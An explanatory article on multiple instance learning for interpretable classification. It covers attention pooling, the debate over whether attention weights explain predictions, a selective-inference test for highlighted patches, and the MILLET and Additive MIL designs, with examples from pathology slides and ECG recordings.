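# Inherent interpretability through multiple instance learning: how classifiers trained on labelled bags locate the inputs behind a prediction

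## Learning from labelled bags

Multiple instance learning is a form of supervised machine learning in which the training labels belong to collections of items, called bags. A bag might be a microscope slide labelled "cancer" or a heart recording labelled "irregular rhythm". The items in a bag, called instances, have no labels. In these examples, they are small patches of the slide or moments of the recording. A model trained on many such bags can predict the labels of new ones, which is enough for some applications. But a doctor with a two-day heart recording also needs to know when the problem occurs, and an engineer who suspects that the model relies on an equipment fault needs to know which part of the recording led to the prediction. Some models can provide both the label and the location of the evidence for it, even though only the bags are labelled in their training data.

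*Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles* (Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez, 1997) introduced the problem with a story about a locksmith. Every member of an office's staff carries a key chain, and one key on each chain opens the supply room. The locksmith wants to work out what shape of key opens the door, but can't try the keys in it. The uncooperative staff hand over whole chains without pointing to the right key. Chains from people in other businesses, none of whose keys open the room, would help a good deal.

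Suppose keys come in four shapes, A to D. One chain holds A, B and C, and another holds B and D. The owners of both can get into a locked room. A third chain holds A and D, and its owner cannot get in. The third chain rules out A and D, so the second owner must be using B. B also explains why the first owner can get in. The labels don't show whether C opens the door too. In this example, the chains are the bags, the keys are the instances, and whether the owner can get in is the bag label.

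The story illustrates a practical problem in drug design. A molecule can twist into many shapes by rotating its bonds, and one or a few of those shapes fit the site on the target where a drug has to bind. An experiment shows whether the molecule works, but not which shape is responsible. Dietterich and colleagues tested their algorithms on musk odour, using molecules that people had judged active or inactive. They described each shape by 166 numbers, most of them distances from a central point to the molecule's surface. Their best algorithm looked for ranges of those numbers that included at least one shape of every active molecule and no shape of any inactive one. Its predictions were 89% correct. Algorithms that ignored the ambiguity about which shape was responsible did very poorly.

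### The standard assumption, and looser ones

Dietterich and colleagues built a rule into their definition of the problem: one positive instance is enough to make a bag positive, and a bag without any is negative. Give each of the K instances in a bag a hidden label y, equal to 1 if the instance is positive and 0 if not. The bag label is then

Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, y_K).

Foulds and Frank, in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, call this the standard assumption and note that it is equivalent to a logical "or" over the instances. The assumption is asymmetric, because a negative bag label sets all K hidden labels to 0, while a positive one excludes only the case in which they are all 0. Swapping the names "positive" and "negative" therefore produces a different problem, in which a bag is positive only when all its instances are.

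Neural networks for multiple instance learning often break this rule. In *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, Raff and Holt (2023) built artificial data sets with an easy cue that the rule forbids and a slightly harder one that it allows, then altered the forbidden cue at test time. All five prominent deep models they examined failed. These models could learn to predict "positive" unless some instance counted against it, thereby treating the absence of such an instance as evidence. Two less popular models passed the basic test, including one that takes the maximum of its instance scores. Where a single malignant cell is the criterion for cancer, the failure is serious because a model can do well in the laboratory for a reason that will not hold in the clinic.

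The standard assumption is false for many other problems. Foulds and Frank give the example of sorting photographs into beaches, oceans and deserts, with regions of the image as instances. An ocean has water and no sand, a desert has sand and no water, and a beach has both. The rule for beaches therefore has to be "at least one sand region and at least one water region", which the maximum above cannot express. In *Multiple Instance Learning*, Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) add the example of a traffic jam, where each car is a positive instance but one car is not a jam. They use "collective assumption" for every rule under which more than one instance defines the bag label.

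*Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) allows one negative class and any number of positive ones, and separates the question of which instances matter from the question of which class each one supports. With only two classes and the standard assumption, answering the first question also answers the second, because only positive instances matter. When a bag can hold instances of several positive classes, a list of important instances no longer shows which class each one supports, so an explanation must answer both questions.

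In pathology, the bag is a slide image of several billion pixels and the instances are tiles cut from it. Bilal, Jewsbury and colleagues (2022) warn in *An Aggregation of Aggregation Methods in Computational Pathology* that having multiple classes may violate the basic assumption. Slides of every class may also contain tiles irrelevant to the label. They suggest that such cases might be better described as "weakly supervised learning", the broader term for learning from labels less detailed than the task requires.

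### A time series as a bag

A time series is a sequence of measurements, and it fits the same scheme, with the series as the bag and each time point as an instance. *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) builds a framework called MILLET on this idea. One of its data sets imitates a week of web traffic with a reading every ten minutes, so each bag has 1,008 instances, and each instance is a single number. In a standard hospital electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through twelve leads, each instance would be twelve numbers. Researchers on time series commonly use "instance" to mean a whole series, so the word can have a different meaning in their papers.

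Much of the older theory treats the instances in a bag as unordered, like keys on a ring. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) assumes that instances have no order and do not depend on one another, so shuffling a bag must leave the prediction unchanged. This assumption fails for heartbeats, because a beat is early only in relation to the beats around it. MILLET therefore requires a model that respects the order of the time points, but it imposes no other rule about how the hidden labels of the points determine the label of the series.

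Labels for single time points are rare mainly because they take a long time to make. A cardiologist can name the rhythm of a recording far more quickly than mark where each abnormality begins and ends, and *Weakly Supervised Arrhythmia Detection Based on Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) notes that recordings from portable monitors can run past 48 hours. Hospital archives mostly hold labels for whole recordings, and this has not changed much since 2020. *IECG* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that MIMIC-IV-ECG, a collection of over 800,000 recordings, has diagnoses for whole recordings but no marked regions.

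One way around the shortage is to write down what experts look for and have a program apply the labels. Goswami, Boecking and Dubrawski (2022), in *Weak Supervision for Affordable Modeling of Electrocardiogram Data*, estimated labels for more than 100,000 heartbeats from six hand-written rules. Nguyen and colleagues turn textbook criteria, such as an interval of more than 200 milliseconds between two parts of the beat, into approximate maps of the abnormal regions, and train their model's attention to match these maps. Their model scores 75.55% on a measure of localisation where guessing scores 50%, better than the methods they compared it with. Such rules can be written only if someone already knows the signs. Multiple instance learning needs only the bag labels, and the model has to find the signs itself.

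### Encoder, pooling, classifier

Ilse and colleagues describe a bag classifier as three steps, which common neural networks for time series also follow. First, an encoder turns the input into one embedding per instance, a vector of numbers (128 in MILLET's experiments) that represents that instance. Because the encoder combines neighbouring readings, a time point's embedding usually reflects the stretch of the series around it. Pooling then combines all the embeddings into a single vector. Finally, a classifier turns that vector into one logit per class, a score that a fixed function converts into a probability.

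The usual choice for pooling is the plain average. With z₁ to z_t for the embeddings of t time points,

logits = classifier((z₁ + z₂ + … + z_t) / t).

Averaging takes little compute, has no parameters to train, and yields a vector of the same size however long the series is. It also discards the location of the evidence. For the week of web traffic, it reduces 1,008 embeddings of 128 numbers each (129,024 numbers in all) to 128 numbers, and the result is the same whatever order the embeddings are in.

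The average also doesn't distinguish concentrated evidence from diffuse evidence. Suppose a series has ten time points, each with an embedding of one number. Nine 0s and one 10 average to 1, and so do ten 1s. The classifier therefore computes the same logits for both series, although all the evidence in the first comes from one time point.

The network still contains the individual embeddings at that stage, and class activation mapping can recover a map of the series by applying the classifier's weights to each one. Alternatively, the classifier can score every instance before pooling combines the scores, which makes the map a by-product of the prediction. Ilse and colleagues warned that, without instance labels to learn from, the instance classifier may be poorly trained and add error to the bag prediction. In MILLET's tests on 85 data sets, the best of its designs, which scores instances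 before pooling, had a mean accuracy of 0.846, against 0.841 for ordinary averaging. The difference is too small to count as much of an improvement, but it suggests that producing the map need not reduce accuracy.

### Inherent and post-hoc explanation

An explanation is inherent when it consists of quantities the model uses to compute its prediction, such as scores that it adds up. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure run after training.

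LIME and SHAP, two widely used post-hoc methods, explain a prediction using only the model's inputs and outputs. For a bag, they delete a random subset of the instances, record the model's output for the rest, and repeat this many times. They then fit a simple additive formula to the results, with one coefficient per instance, and present the coefficients as the explanation. The formula approximates the model near one particular input, and the approximation can be poor, especially when there are a thousand time points and only a few hundred deletions to fit the formula on. The procedure is also slow. Early and colleagues ran SHAP with 500 samples per explanation and found MILLET more than 800 times faster, because MILLET computes its scores in the same single run of the network as the prediction.

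Post-hoc methods are more general because they work on a model that someone else has built and trained. For that reason, Early, Evers and Ramchurn developed versions that work on any multiple instance model. An inherent explanation requires a model designed to provide it from the start. "Inherent" describes only where the scores come from, so if the model makes a mistake, the explanation will faithfully show the mistaken scores.

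### Four numbers for one heartbeat

Readers of a coloured map over a time series can easily confuse four quantities. An instance's true label is a fact about it, or at least an expert judgement, such as whether a heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction (PVC), an early beat that starts in the heart's lower chambers. The model never receives this label in training. An attention weight is a learned non-negative number that scales how much the instance counts in pooling, and in the common designs it is the same for every class. The instance prediction is the set of class scores the model assigns to that instance. The contribution is the signed amount that the instance adds to the bag's logit for a given class after pooling applies its weights.

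In an example with invented numbers, a recording has four beats, and each beat is an instance. The model multiplies each instance prediction by its attention weight and averages the products.

| Beat | True label | Attention weight | Instance prediction for PVC | Contribution to the PVC logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: normal | not PVC | 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.100 |
| 2: premature | PVC | 0.8 | +5.0 | +1.000 |
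| 3: normal, after a pause | not PVC | 0.9 | −1.0 | −0.225 |
| 4: normal, distorted by movement | not PVC | 0.1 | +6.0 | +0.150 |

Beat 2 contributes 0.8 × 5.0 / 4 = 1.000. The four contributions sum to the bag's logit, 0.825, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.70 that the recording contains a PVC.

A map of the attention weights would highlight beat 3, which counts against the diagnosis. A map of the instance predictions would highlight beat 4, a false alarm that its low attention weight almost cancels. The contributions rank beat 2 highest, and only they add up to the model's output. They show how the model reached its output, even where it is medically wrong, as with the +0.150 for beat 4. Models that use attention to average embeddings, as Ilse and colleagues proposed, have no instance predictions to include in the table. Ilse and colleagues describe the attention weights in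 such models as a proxy for those scores.

Only an experiment can show how closely instance predictions match the true labels, and good bag predictions are weak evidence of a close match. Carbonneau and colleagues explain that, under the standard assumption, a model classifies a positive bag correctly if it identifies just one of the positive instances, whatever errors it makes on the others. But it misclassifies a negative bag if it labels even one instance positive, so a model that misjudges 1% of the instances in every negative bag is 99% accurate on those instances and 0% accurate on the bags.

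Liu and colleagues could check whether their networks located the right beats, because cardiologists had labelled every beat in one of their databases. They cut the recordings into 20-second segments and trained the networks only on which types of beat occurred in each. The networks made a prediction at every sampling point and then pooled the predictions. With plain averaging, the normal beats tend to outweigh a lone premature ventricular contraction (PVC), and the network found 67.3% of PVCs. A version that took the highest score across the peaks of the heartbeats found 95.3%. Atrial premature beats, which start early in the heart's upper chambers, were harder to find. The averaging network found 25.4% of them, and the other version found 72.3%. In one segment that they plotted, the averaging network had spread its predictions of atrial premature beats over almost every heartbeat and missed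 the real one.

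## Attention weights as a measure of importance

Attention pooling learns a weight for each instance instead of counting them all equally, as plain averaging does. Maps of these weights are still a standard way to explain slide classifiers, although the case for reading the weights as a measure of importance is weaker than the maps' popularity suggests.

### How attention pooling works

In the version that Ilse and colleagues proposed in 2018, a small scoring network takes each of a bag's K embeddings (z₁ to z_K) separately and computes one number from it:

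s_k = w · tanh(V z_k)

The matrix V turns the embedding into a new list of numbers, tanh squashes each of them into the range from −1 to 1, and the vector w combines them into a single score. Ilse and colleagues tried lists of 64, 128 and 256 numbers and found little difference. A function called softmax then turns the K scores into attention weights:

a_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K))

The weights are all positive and sum to 1, however many instances the bag holds. Pooling multiplies each embedding by its weight and adds up the results:

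pooled vector = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_K z_K

The bag classifier computes its prediction from this vector alone. Training adjusts the encoder, the scoring network and the classifier together to predict the bag labels correctly, but it does not check whether the high weights fall on the right instances.

Between −1 and 1, tanh is close to a straight line, which could limit what the scoring network learns. The gated variant therefore multiplies each tanh output by a second learned number:

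s_k = w · (tanh(V z_k) ⊙ sigmoid(U z_k))

Here U is another matrix, sigmoid maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The gate changed accuracy only slightly, from 74.5% to 75.5% on a set of breast cancer images and from 90.4% to 89.8% on a set of colon cancer images.

A model can also apply sigmoid to each score separately instead of using softmax. The heartbeat example in the previous section used sigmoid weights, which is why they summed to 2.0. The table below compares the two methods on a made-up bag of three instances, before and after adding a copy of instance A.

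| Instance | Score | Softmax weight, three instances | Softmax weight, with the copy | Sigmoid weight, either bag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Copy of A | 2 | – | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Softmax weights always sum to 1. A's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.40 although its score hasn't changed, so a softmax weight shows only how an instance compares with the others in its bag. If a slide holds a thousand identical tumour patches, none of them can have a weight above 0.001. The weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the bag is relevant, whereas sigmoid weights can all be close to 0. However, the sum of sigmoid weights grows with the size of the bag unless the model corrects for it, for example by dividing by the number of instances.

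### Nines and cancer cells

Ilse and colleagues argued that the high weights in a positive bag should ideally go to the positive instances, which they called key instances. They tested the method on bags of handwritten digits, counting a bag as positive if it contained at least one 9. With only 50 to 150 training bags of about ten digits each, attention pooling predicted the bag labels clearly better than taking the average or the maximum. In one example bag of 13 digits, the high weights fell on all the nines.

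Their second kind of evidence came from 100 colon cancer images with type labels for 22,444 cell nuclei. An image counted as positive if it contained an epithelial cell, the type in which colon cancer starts. Attention pooling reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for the best of the simpler methods. Maps of the weights looked much like maps of the labelled epithelial cells. This was encouraging for a model trained only on image labels, but the evidence about location consisted of example pictures.

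*Sparse Network Inversion for Key Instance Detection in Multiple Instance Learning* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2020) compares attention pooling with a model that scores each instance and takes the maximum. Attention was better at labelling bags, with 99.6% accuracy against 80.4% on grids of 400 digits and 90.9% against 86.8% on colon images. It was worse at finding the positive instances, which were nines in the grids and epithelial cells in the colon images. Its weights were concentrated on a few easily recognised positive instances, and the rest looked negative. This is expected, since one clear 9 is enough to determine the bag label. On breast cancer images, attention found positive instances better than the other model did, but still not well.

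Attention heatmaps can also mislead on negative bags. Ilse and colleagues rescaled the weights in each image so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, which gives every image a brightest patch, even if the tissue is healthy. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) used the same rescaling to map five slides and found strong false alarms in the negative ones. Class probabilities derived for each patch from the same trained model correctly marked most of those regions as negative. The false alarms are therefore partly due to how the maps are drawn, but a map of unscaled softmax weights would not show that a slide is healthy either.

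### From high weight to reason

Even if the weights landed on every key instance, they would not yet explain the prediction. Someone who sees a bright patch and concludes "the model predicted cancer because of this" has made a chain of inferences:

1. The patch has a high attention weight.
2. Its embedding therefore makes up a large part of the pooled vector.
3. The patch therefore has a large effect on the logits.
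4. That effect favours the class the model predicted.
5. The model therefore predicted this class because of the tissue at that spot.

An instance's attention weight does not give its share of the pooled vector when embeddings differ in length, because a weight of 0.6 on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing. Weights can also mislead in large bags. If the highest weight among 10,000 patches is 0.05, the other patches together hold 95% of the total weight.

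A large share of the pooled vector need not mean a large effect on the output. Suppose the classifier is linear, so that each class has its own weight vector c. Instance k then adds

a_k × (c · z_k)

to the logit of that class. The second factor is zero whenever the embedding is perpendicular to c, and the classifier then ignores the instance whatever its attention weight. With further layers after pooling, the effect of one instance also depends on what else is in the bag. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) points out that patches with low attention can contribute substantially to the prediction because of such non-linear layers.

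The largest gap in attention weights as a measure of importance is that they don't show the direction of an input's effect. They have no sign and are usually not tied to a class, so a patch with a high weight may count against the prediction, as beat 3 did in the heartbeat example. If we reverse the sign of every parameter in the linear classifier of a trained two-class model, each prediction flips, from "cancer" to "healthy" or the other way round, but the attention map stays exactly the same, so the map alone cannot explain either prediction.

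Pathology researchers now state these limits fairly openly. *ReaMIL* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees that the highly weighted patches are enough to recover the prediction, or that the remaining patches carry no evidence. One can check both by deleting patches and recording the change in output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) still lists "highlights decision-driving patches" among the strengths of attention, but also warns that attention weights capture correlation rather than causation and are sensitive to stains, scanners and the practices of particular hospitals. That warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that attention highlights the patches driving a decision. Some newer work, such as *CAR-MIL* (2026), adds counterfactual attention to training.

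The final inference, from an embedding back to a location in the input, depends on the encoder. If the encoder processes each patch separately, the embedding describes only that patch. But encoders for time series and text usually mix neighbouring inputs, so a high weight may reflect information from elsewhere in the input. Researchers in language processing encountered this problem early.

### The dispute in language processing

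Text classifiers of the late 2010s in effect treated each text as a bag and its words as instances. They combined the word embeddings by attention pooling, often with the same tanh scoring formula, and researchers presented the highlighted words as the model's reasons. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that for attention weights to count as an explanation, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

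For the first condition, they measured each word's importance by the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and by the change in output after deleting the word. They compared the resulting rankings with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Their main encoder was a recurrent network that processes the text in both directions, so each word's embedding can carry information about all the others. With this encoder, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their data sets, compared with 0.48 to 0.84 for a simple encoder that processes each word separately.

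To test the second condition, they kept a trained model's embeddings and changed only its weights. In one bad film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Another set of weights highlighted "was" and gave the same output, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Randomly shuffling that review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. A deliberate search often found weights that were almost as different from the originals as mathematically possible but changed the output by no more than 0.01. Hospital notes on patients with diabetes were an exception, because a few words in them nearly settle the diagnosis, and moving weight away from those words did change the prediction.

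Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights rank the embeddings that enter the pooling step by importance, whatever those embeddings represent. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. In models that pool sentences, neither removing the highest-weighted sentence in this way nor removing a random one changed the decision for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the data set. This is probably partly because texts repeat information, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences. When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was usually the removal of the highest-weighted sentence, so the weights carried some information about importance.

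Serrano and Smith ranked items by attention or by gradients, then removed them from the top down until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. For every model with an encoder that mixes information across items, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

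Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the comparison with other importance measures but rejected the argument from alternative weights. The film reviews in the data average 179 words, and the classifier reduces each review to a single number, so it is no surprise that many weightings give the same result. They wrote that "Existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention offers an explanation, and finding a second one doesn't make the first false. They also objected that no actual model had produced the alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched afresh for every text.

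They first tested whether the models needed attention at all. On two sets of news articles, making all the weights equal barely reduced performance, so these data could not settle whether attention weights measure importance. On the diabetes notes, the F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false detections) fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also froze the attention weights from a trained model and used them in a simpler network that processes each word alone. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the frozen weights, 0.888 when it learned its own and 0.863 with equal weights. The frozen weights therefore held information about which words matter that was useful outside the model that learned them.

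Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to copy the original's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. This was harder than changing the weights one text at a time, but on film reviews a model with clearly different attention matched the original's performance. When the simpler network was guided by weights from this adversarial training, it scored only 0.700 on film reviews, though on notes about anaemia it did as well as with the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that their results should make anyone looking for the one true account of how a model reached its output cautious. Their defence applies more to plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, than to faithful ones.

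Later work has not settled the question. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same adversarial training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the training failed to produce different weights on those tasks. The ease of finding alternative weights may therefore be partly a feature of simple classification, which is also what most multiple instance models do. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran experiments with people on tasks where attention does agree with other importance measures. They still judged attention negatively as a way to build trust in the model, but trust is separate from faithfulness.

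These results are weaker evidence against attention for slide images than the papers' titles suggest. A slide model that encodes each patch separately resembles the simple text encoders, for which attention agreed best with the other measures. Time series models usually mix neighbouring points, so they are closer to the encoders for which attention agreed less well. In both kinds of model, attention weights don't show which class an input supports. Jain and Wallace compared attention with the sizes of gradients and of changes in output, ignoring their signs, so even perfect agreement would not show which class a word supports.

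### A significance test for highly weighted patches

A doctor looking at a bright patch may have a more modest question than why the model made its prediction, namely whether there is anything unusual about the patch at all. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, turned this into a hypothesis test. They select a patch whose attention score exceeds a threshold. From a separate collection of normal patches they take the k most similar ones, and among those they choose the most central as the reference. The test statistic is the distance between the selected patch and its reference, in units of the noise:

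T = ‖patch − reference‖ / (√2 σ)

The null hypothesis is that the two patches are the same apart from random noise with standard deviation σ. If both patches had been fixed in advance, T would follow a chi distribution, and the p-value would be the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed. But the procedure chooses both patches using the same data it then tests. Selecting for high attention favours patches that noise has made look abnormal, which makes p-values too small. Choosing a reference for its similarity shrinks the distance, which makes them too large. The naive p-value does not correct for either effect, and which effect is larger depends on the settings.

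Selective inference corrects for this by comparing the observed distance only with distances that would have led to the same choices. Hashimoto and colleagues hold everything in the data fixed except the length of the difference between the two patches. They find every length at which the patch would still pass the threshold and the same reference would be selected. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one within that restricted range. If the noise is Gaussian and its size is known, the test rejects a true null hypothesis at exactly the chosen rate.

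On artificial data with a 5% significance level, the corrected test kept its false alarm rate close to 5% throughout. The naive test was too cautious in the main runs, because the choice of a similar reference had the stronger effect. It produced far too many false alarms only when the attention threshold was so strict that only one normal instance in 10,000 would pass. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the naive p-value to allow for the number of possible choices, rarely rejected the null hypothesis.

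The test on real tissue used lymph node slides from one medical centre, 30 normal and 9 with large breast cancer metastases.

| Method | Rejected in normal slides (297 patches) | Rejected in tumour slides (1,962 patches) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full selective test | 3.7% | 57.0% |
| Selective test using only the range around the observed distance | 3.7% | 46.8% |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.0% | 11.7% |

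These percentages stand in for the false alarm rate and the power (the chance of detecting a real difference), because nobody knows for each pair whether the two patches truly differ. Tumour slides also contain healthy tissue, so the full test may have been right not to reject some of the 43%. The researchers also had to estimate the noise from other normal slides, and the exact guarantee doesn't cover that step. The result is still useful because it shows that many patches an attention map would highlight were not detectably different from normal tissue.

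The test does not use the bag classifier, so it can show that a patch differs from a normal one but not that the patch drove the prediction. Reversing the sign of every number in the classifier, as in the thought experiment above, would flip the predictions and leave all the p-values unchanged. In the lymph node experiment, the distances were based on 192 numbers per patch derived from a separate image model, rather than on the model's own embeddings. A high score also raises a patch's weight only modestly, because the model applies sigmoid to the scores before softmax, so no patch can have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. In a training bag of 50 patches, the highest possible weight is about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for equal shares. A patch with an odd stain could therefore pass both the attention threshold and the significance test while having almost no influence on the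 slide's predicted label.

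## Scoring each instance before pooling

A model that scores each instance before pooling shows how much each one added to the prediction. These models differ mainly in where they apply the attention weights, if they use any.

### The MILLET framework

Early and colleagues set three requirements for a model in their MILLET framework. It must treat a time series as a bag of time points, respect their order, and predict a class for each time point as a step towards predicting the label of the series. Ordinary convolutional networks already meet the first two requirements and lack only the predictions for individual time points.

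MILLET therefore keeps the encoder of an existing network and replaces the pooling step. Early and colleagues did this with three well-known encoders. FCN is a plain stack of convolutional layers, ResNet adds shortcuts between layers, and InceptionTime runs filters of several lengths in parallel. They compared average pooling with four alternatives. In the table, z is the embedding of a time point, a is its attention weight, f is the classifier, which turns a vector into one logit per class, and "mean" is the average over all time points.

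| Pooling | Logits of the series | What each time point receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | f(mean of z) | nothing |
| Attention | f(mean of a × z) | a weight, the same for every class |
| Instance | mean of f(z) | a score for each class |
| Additive | mean of f(a × z) | a score for each class |
| Conjunctive | mean of a × f(z) | a score for each class, and a weight |

A small scoring network like the one in Ilse and colleagues' model computes the attention weights. Its hidden layer has eight units. Early and colleagues used sigmoid instead of softmax because a time series can be very long.

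Instance, attention and additive pooling come from earlier work, while conjunctive pooling is new in MILLET. It is called conjunctive because a time point needs both a high attention weight and a strong class score to matter much. Early and colleagues expected it to help that the attention and the classifier are trained in parallel. In additive pooling, the attention weights rescale the embeddings before classification, so the classifier can come to rely on that rescaling, whereas in conjunctive pooling the classifier always receives the original embeddings.

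Here is conjunctive pooling for one class, on an invented series of four time points.

| Time point | Class score f(z) | Attention weight | Weight × score | Contribution to the logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.70 | 0.675 |
| 3 | −2.0 | 0.8 | −1.60 | −0.400 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.010 |

The products average to 0.29, which is the logit. Instance pooling averages the class scores without the weights, which gives 0.40. MILLET's conjunctive maps show the products. Each time point's contribution to the logit is its product divided by the number of time points, so products and contributions rank the time points in the same order.

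### Additive MIL

Additive pooling began in pathology. In 2022, Javed, Juyal and colleagues, in *Additive MIL*, started from the standard attention model for slides, which adds up the weighted patch embeddings and passes the total through a small neural network g:

logits = g(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + … + a_K z_K)

They swapped the order of the two operations, so that g processes each weighted embedding separately and the model adds up the results:

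logits = g(a₁z₁) + g(a₂z₂) + … + g(a_K z_K)

The encoder and the attention step are unchanged. Each term on the right is a list with one number per class. These numbers can be positive or negative, and they add up exactly to the logit for each class, however complicated the encoder and g are.

Javed and colleagues also prove that a patch's contribution is proportional to its Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A player's Shapley value is the amount the player adds when joining the group, averaged over every possible joining order. For most models it takes too long to compute exactly, so SHAP estimates it from samples. But if the payoff is a sum of fixed amounts, one per player, each player adds the same amount in every order, and that amount is the Shapley value.

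Additive MIL's decomposition shows exactly how the model reached its logit for the whole slide, but deleting a patch and rerunning the model generally changes the logit by something other than that patch's contribution. The model computes its attention weights with softmax, so removing a patch raises the weights of the remaining patches, which changes their contributions.

Javed and colleagues applied the swap to three models to test whether it reduces accuracy. One model averages the patches, one uses attention, and the third, TransMIL, uses a transformer, a type of network that shares information between patches before pooling. The tasks were detecting breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, distinguishing two types of lung cancer, and distinguishing three types of kidney cancer. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap.

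| Model | Lymph node metastases | Lung cancer type | Kidney cancer type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average pooling | 75.1% → 73.4% | 83.0% → 86.6% | 91.8% → 90.2% |
| Attention pooling | 77.3% → 83.0% | 88.3% → 88.6% | 87.8% → 91.5% |
| TransMIL | 80.5% → 80.5% | 87.8% → 89.5% | 91.5% → 91.1% |

Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in three. The largest gain, for attention pooling on lymph nodes, is about seven of the 129 test slides, and Javed and colleagues give no error bars. They suggest that the additive constraint may reduce overfitting, which is plausible for data sets of under about a thousand slides. But the table is better evidence that the swap does little harm than that it helps.

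They also compared the maps with a pathologist's outlines of all the cancer in the lymph node test slides. They drew two maps of each slide from the same trained additive model, one of the attention weights and one of the contributions, so a difference in accuracy between models could not affect the result. They measured how well each map separated cancerous patches from the rest by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. The contributions scored 0.42 and the attention weights 0.36. At the best threshold for each map, the F1 scores were 0.47 and 0.43 respectively. Both maps did far better than chance, because cancer often covers less than 1% of a slide and a random map would score close to the share of cancerous patches. But the contributions were only modestly better than the attention weights, and even their map would be a poor substitute for the pathologist's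 outlines.

The contributions also helped explain why a model had failed. The model misclassified one slide of papillary kidney cancer as chromophobe, another type. The attention map highlighted a piece of adrenal gland but didn't show how it affected the prediction. The contributions showed that the model had scored the adrenal tissue, which is rare in the data, as evidence for chromophobe cancer, while scoring the papillary regions correctly. In a healthy lymph node that the model had classified as cancerous, the positive contributions came from germinal centres, which are a normal part of the node. Javed and colleagues found the same pattern in several other false positives.

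Their published maps don't add up to the logits, because they passed each contribution through a sigmoid to get a colour value between 0 and 1. Values above 0.5 favour the class and values below 0.5 count against it, so the maps still show the direction of each contribution. But differences between very large contributions mostly disappear, and a patch that supplies most of a logit can look much like one that supplies a tenth of it.

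Javed and colleagues mention two limitations of the design. The maps can only be as fine as the patches the model was trained on, and a model that adds up separate patch scores can express fewer relationships between patches, though they found no data set where this mattered. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* describes Additive MIL as one of only two inherently interpretable models for whole slides, but argues that its heatmaps are of limited use to the people who read them. A heatmap shows which tissue raised the score for cancer, but not what about that tissue raised it.

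### When the classifier is linear

The function g in Additive MIL is a network with non-linear layers. MILLET's classifier is a single linear layer, and this makes several of its pooling methods much more alike than their formulas suggest. For one class, a linear classifier computes

f(z) = w · z + b

where w is the class's weight vector and b is a constant called the bias. The average of a linear function equals the function of the average, so

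w · (mean of z) + b = mean of (w · z + b)

The left side is average pooling and the right side is instance pooling. An ordinary network that averages its embeddings therefore already computes a logit equal to the mean of one score per time point, although its code never produces those scores separately.

Class activation mapping, a method from 2016, recovers instance scores from a trained network with average pooling by computing w · z at every time point. Early and colleagues treat it as a post-hoc method and use it as their baseline. For the same trained weights, its scores differ from those of instance pooling only by the constant b, so the two methods rank the time points identically. Inherent and post-hoc explanations differ little here, because the post-hoc scores average exactly to the logit once b is added to each.

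The constant can still change how a map looks. If b is 0.5 in the four-point example above, subtracting it changes the class scores from 0.2, 3.0, −2.0 and 0.4 to −0.3, 2.5, −2.5 and −0.1. Time points 1 and 4 now appear as weak evidence against the class instead of for it, although the model has not changed. On a map that uses one colour for positive scores and another for negative ones, the colour of a score near zero may depend on whether the software included the bias.

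A similar calculation applies to the methods with attention weights:

- Attention pooling: w · (mean of a × z) + b = mean of (a × w · z) + b
- Additive pooling: mean of (w · (a × z) + b) = mean of (a × w · z) + b
- Conjunctive pooling: mean of (a × (w · z + b)) = mean of (a × w · z) + b × (mean of a)

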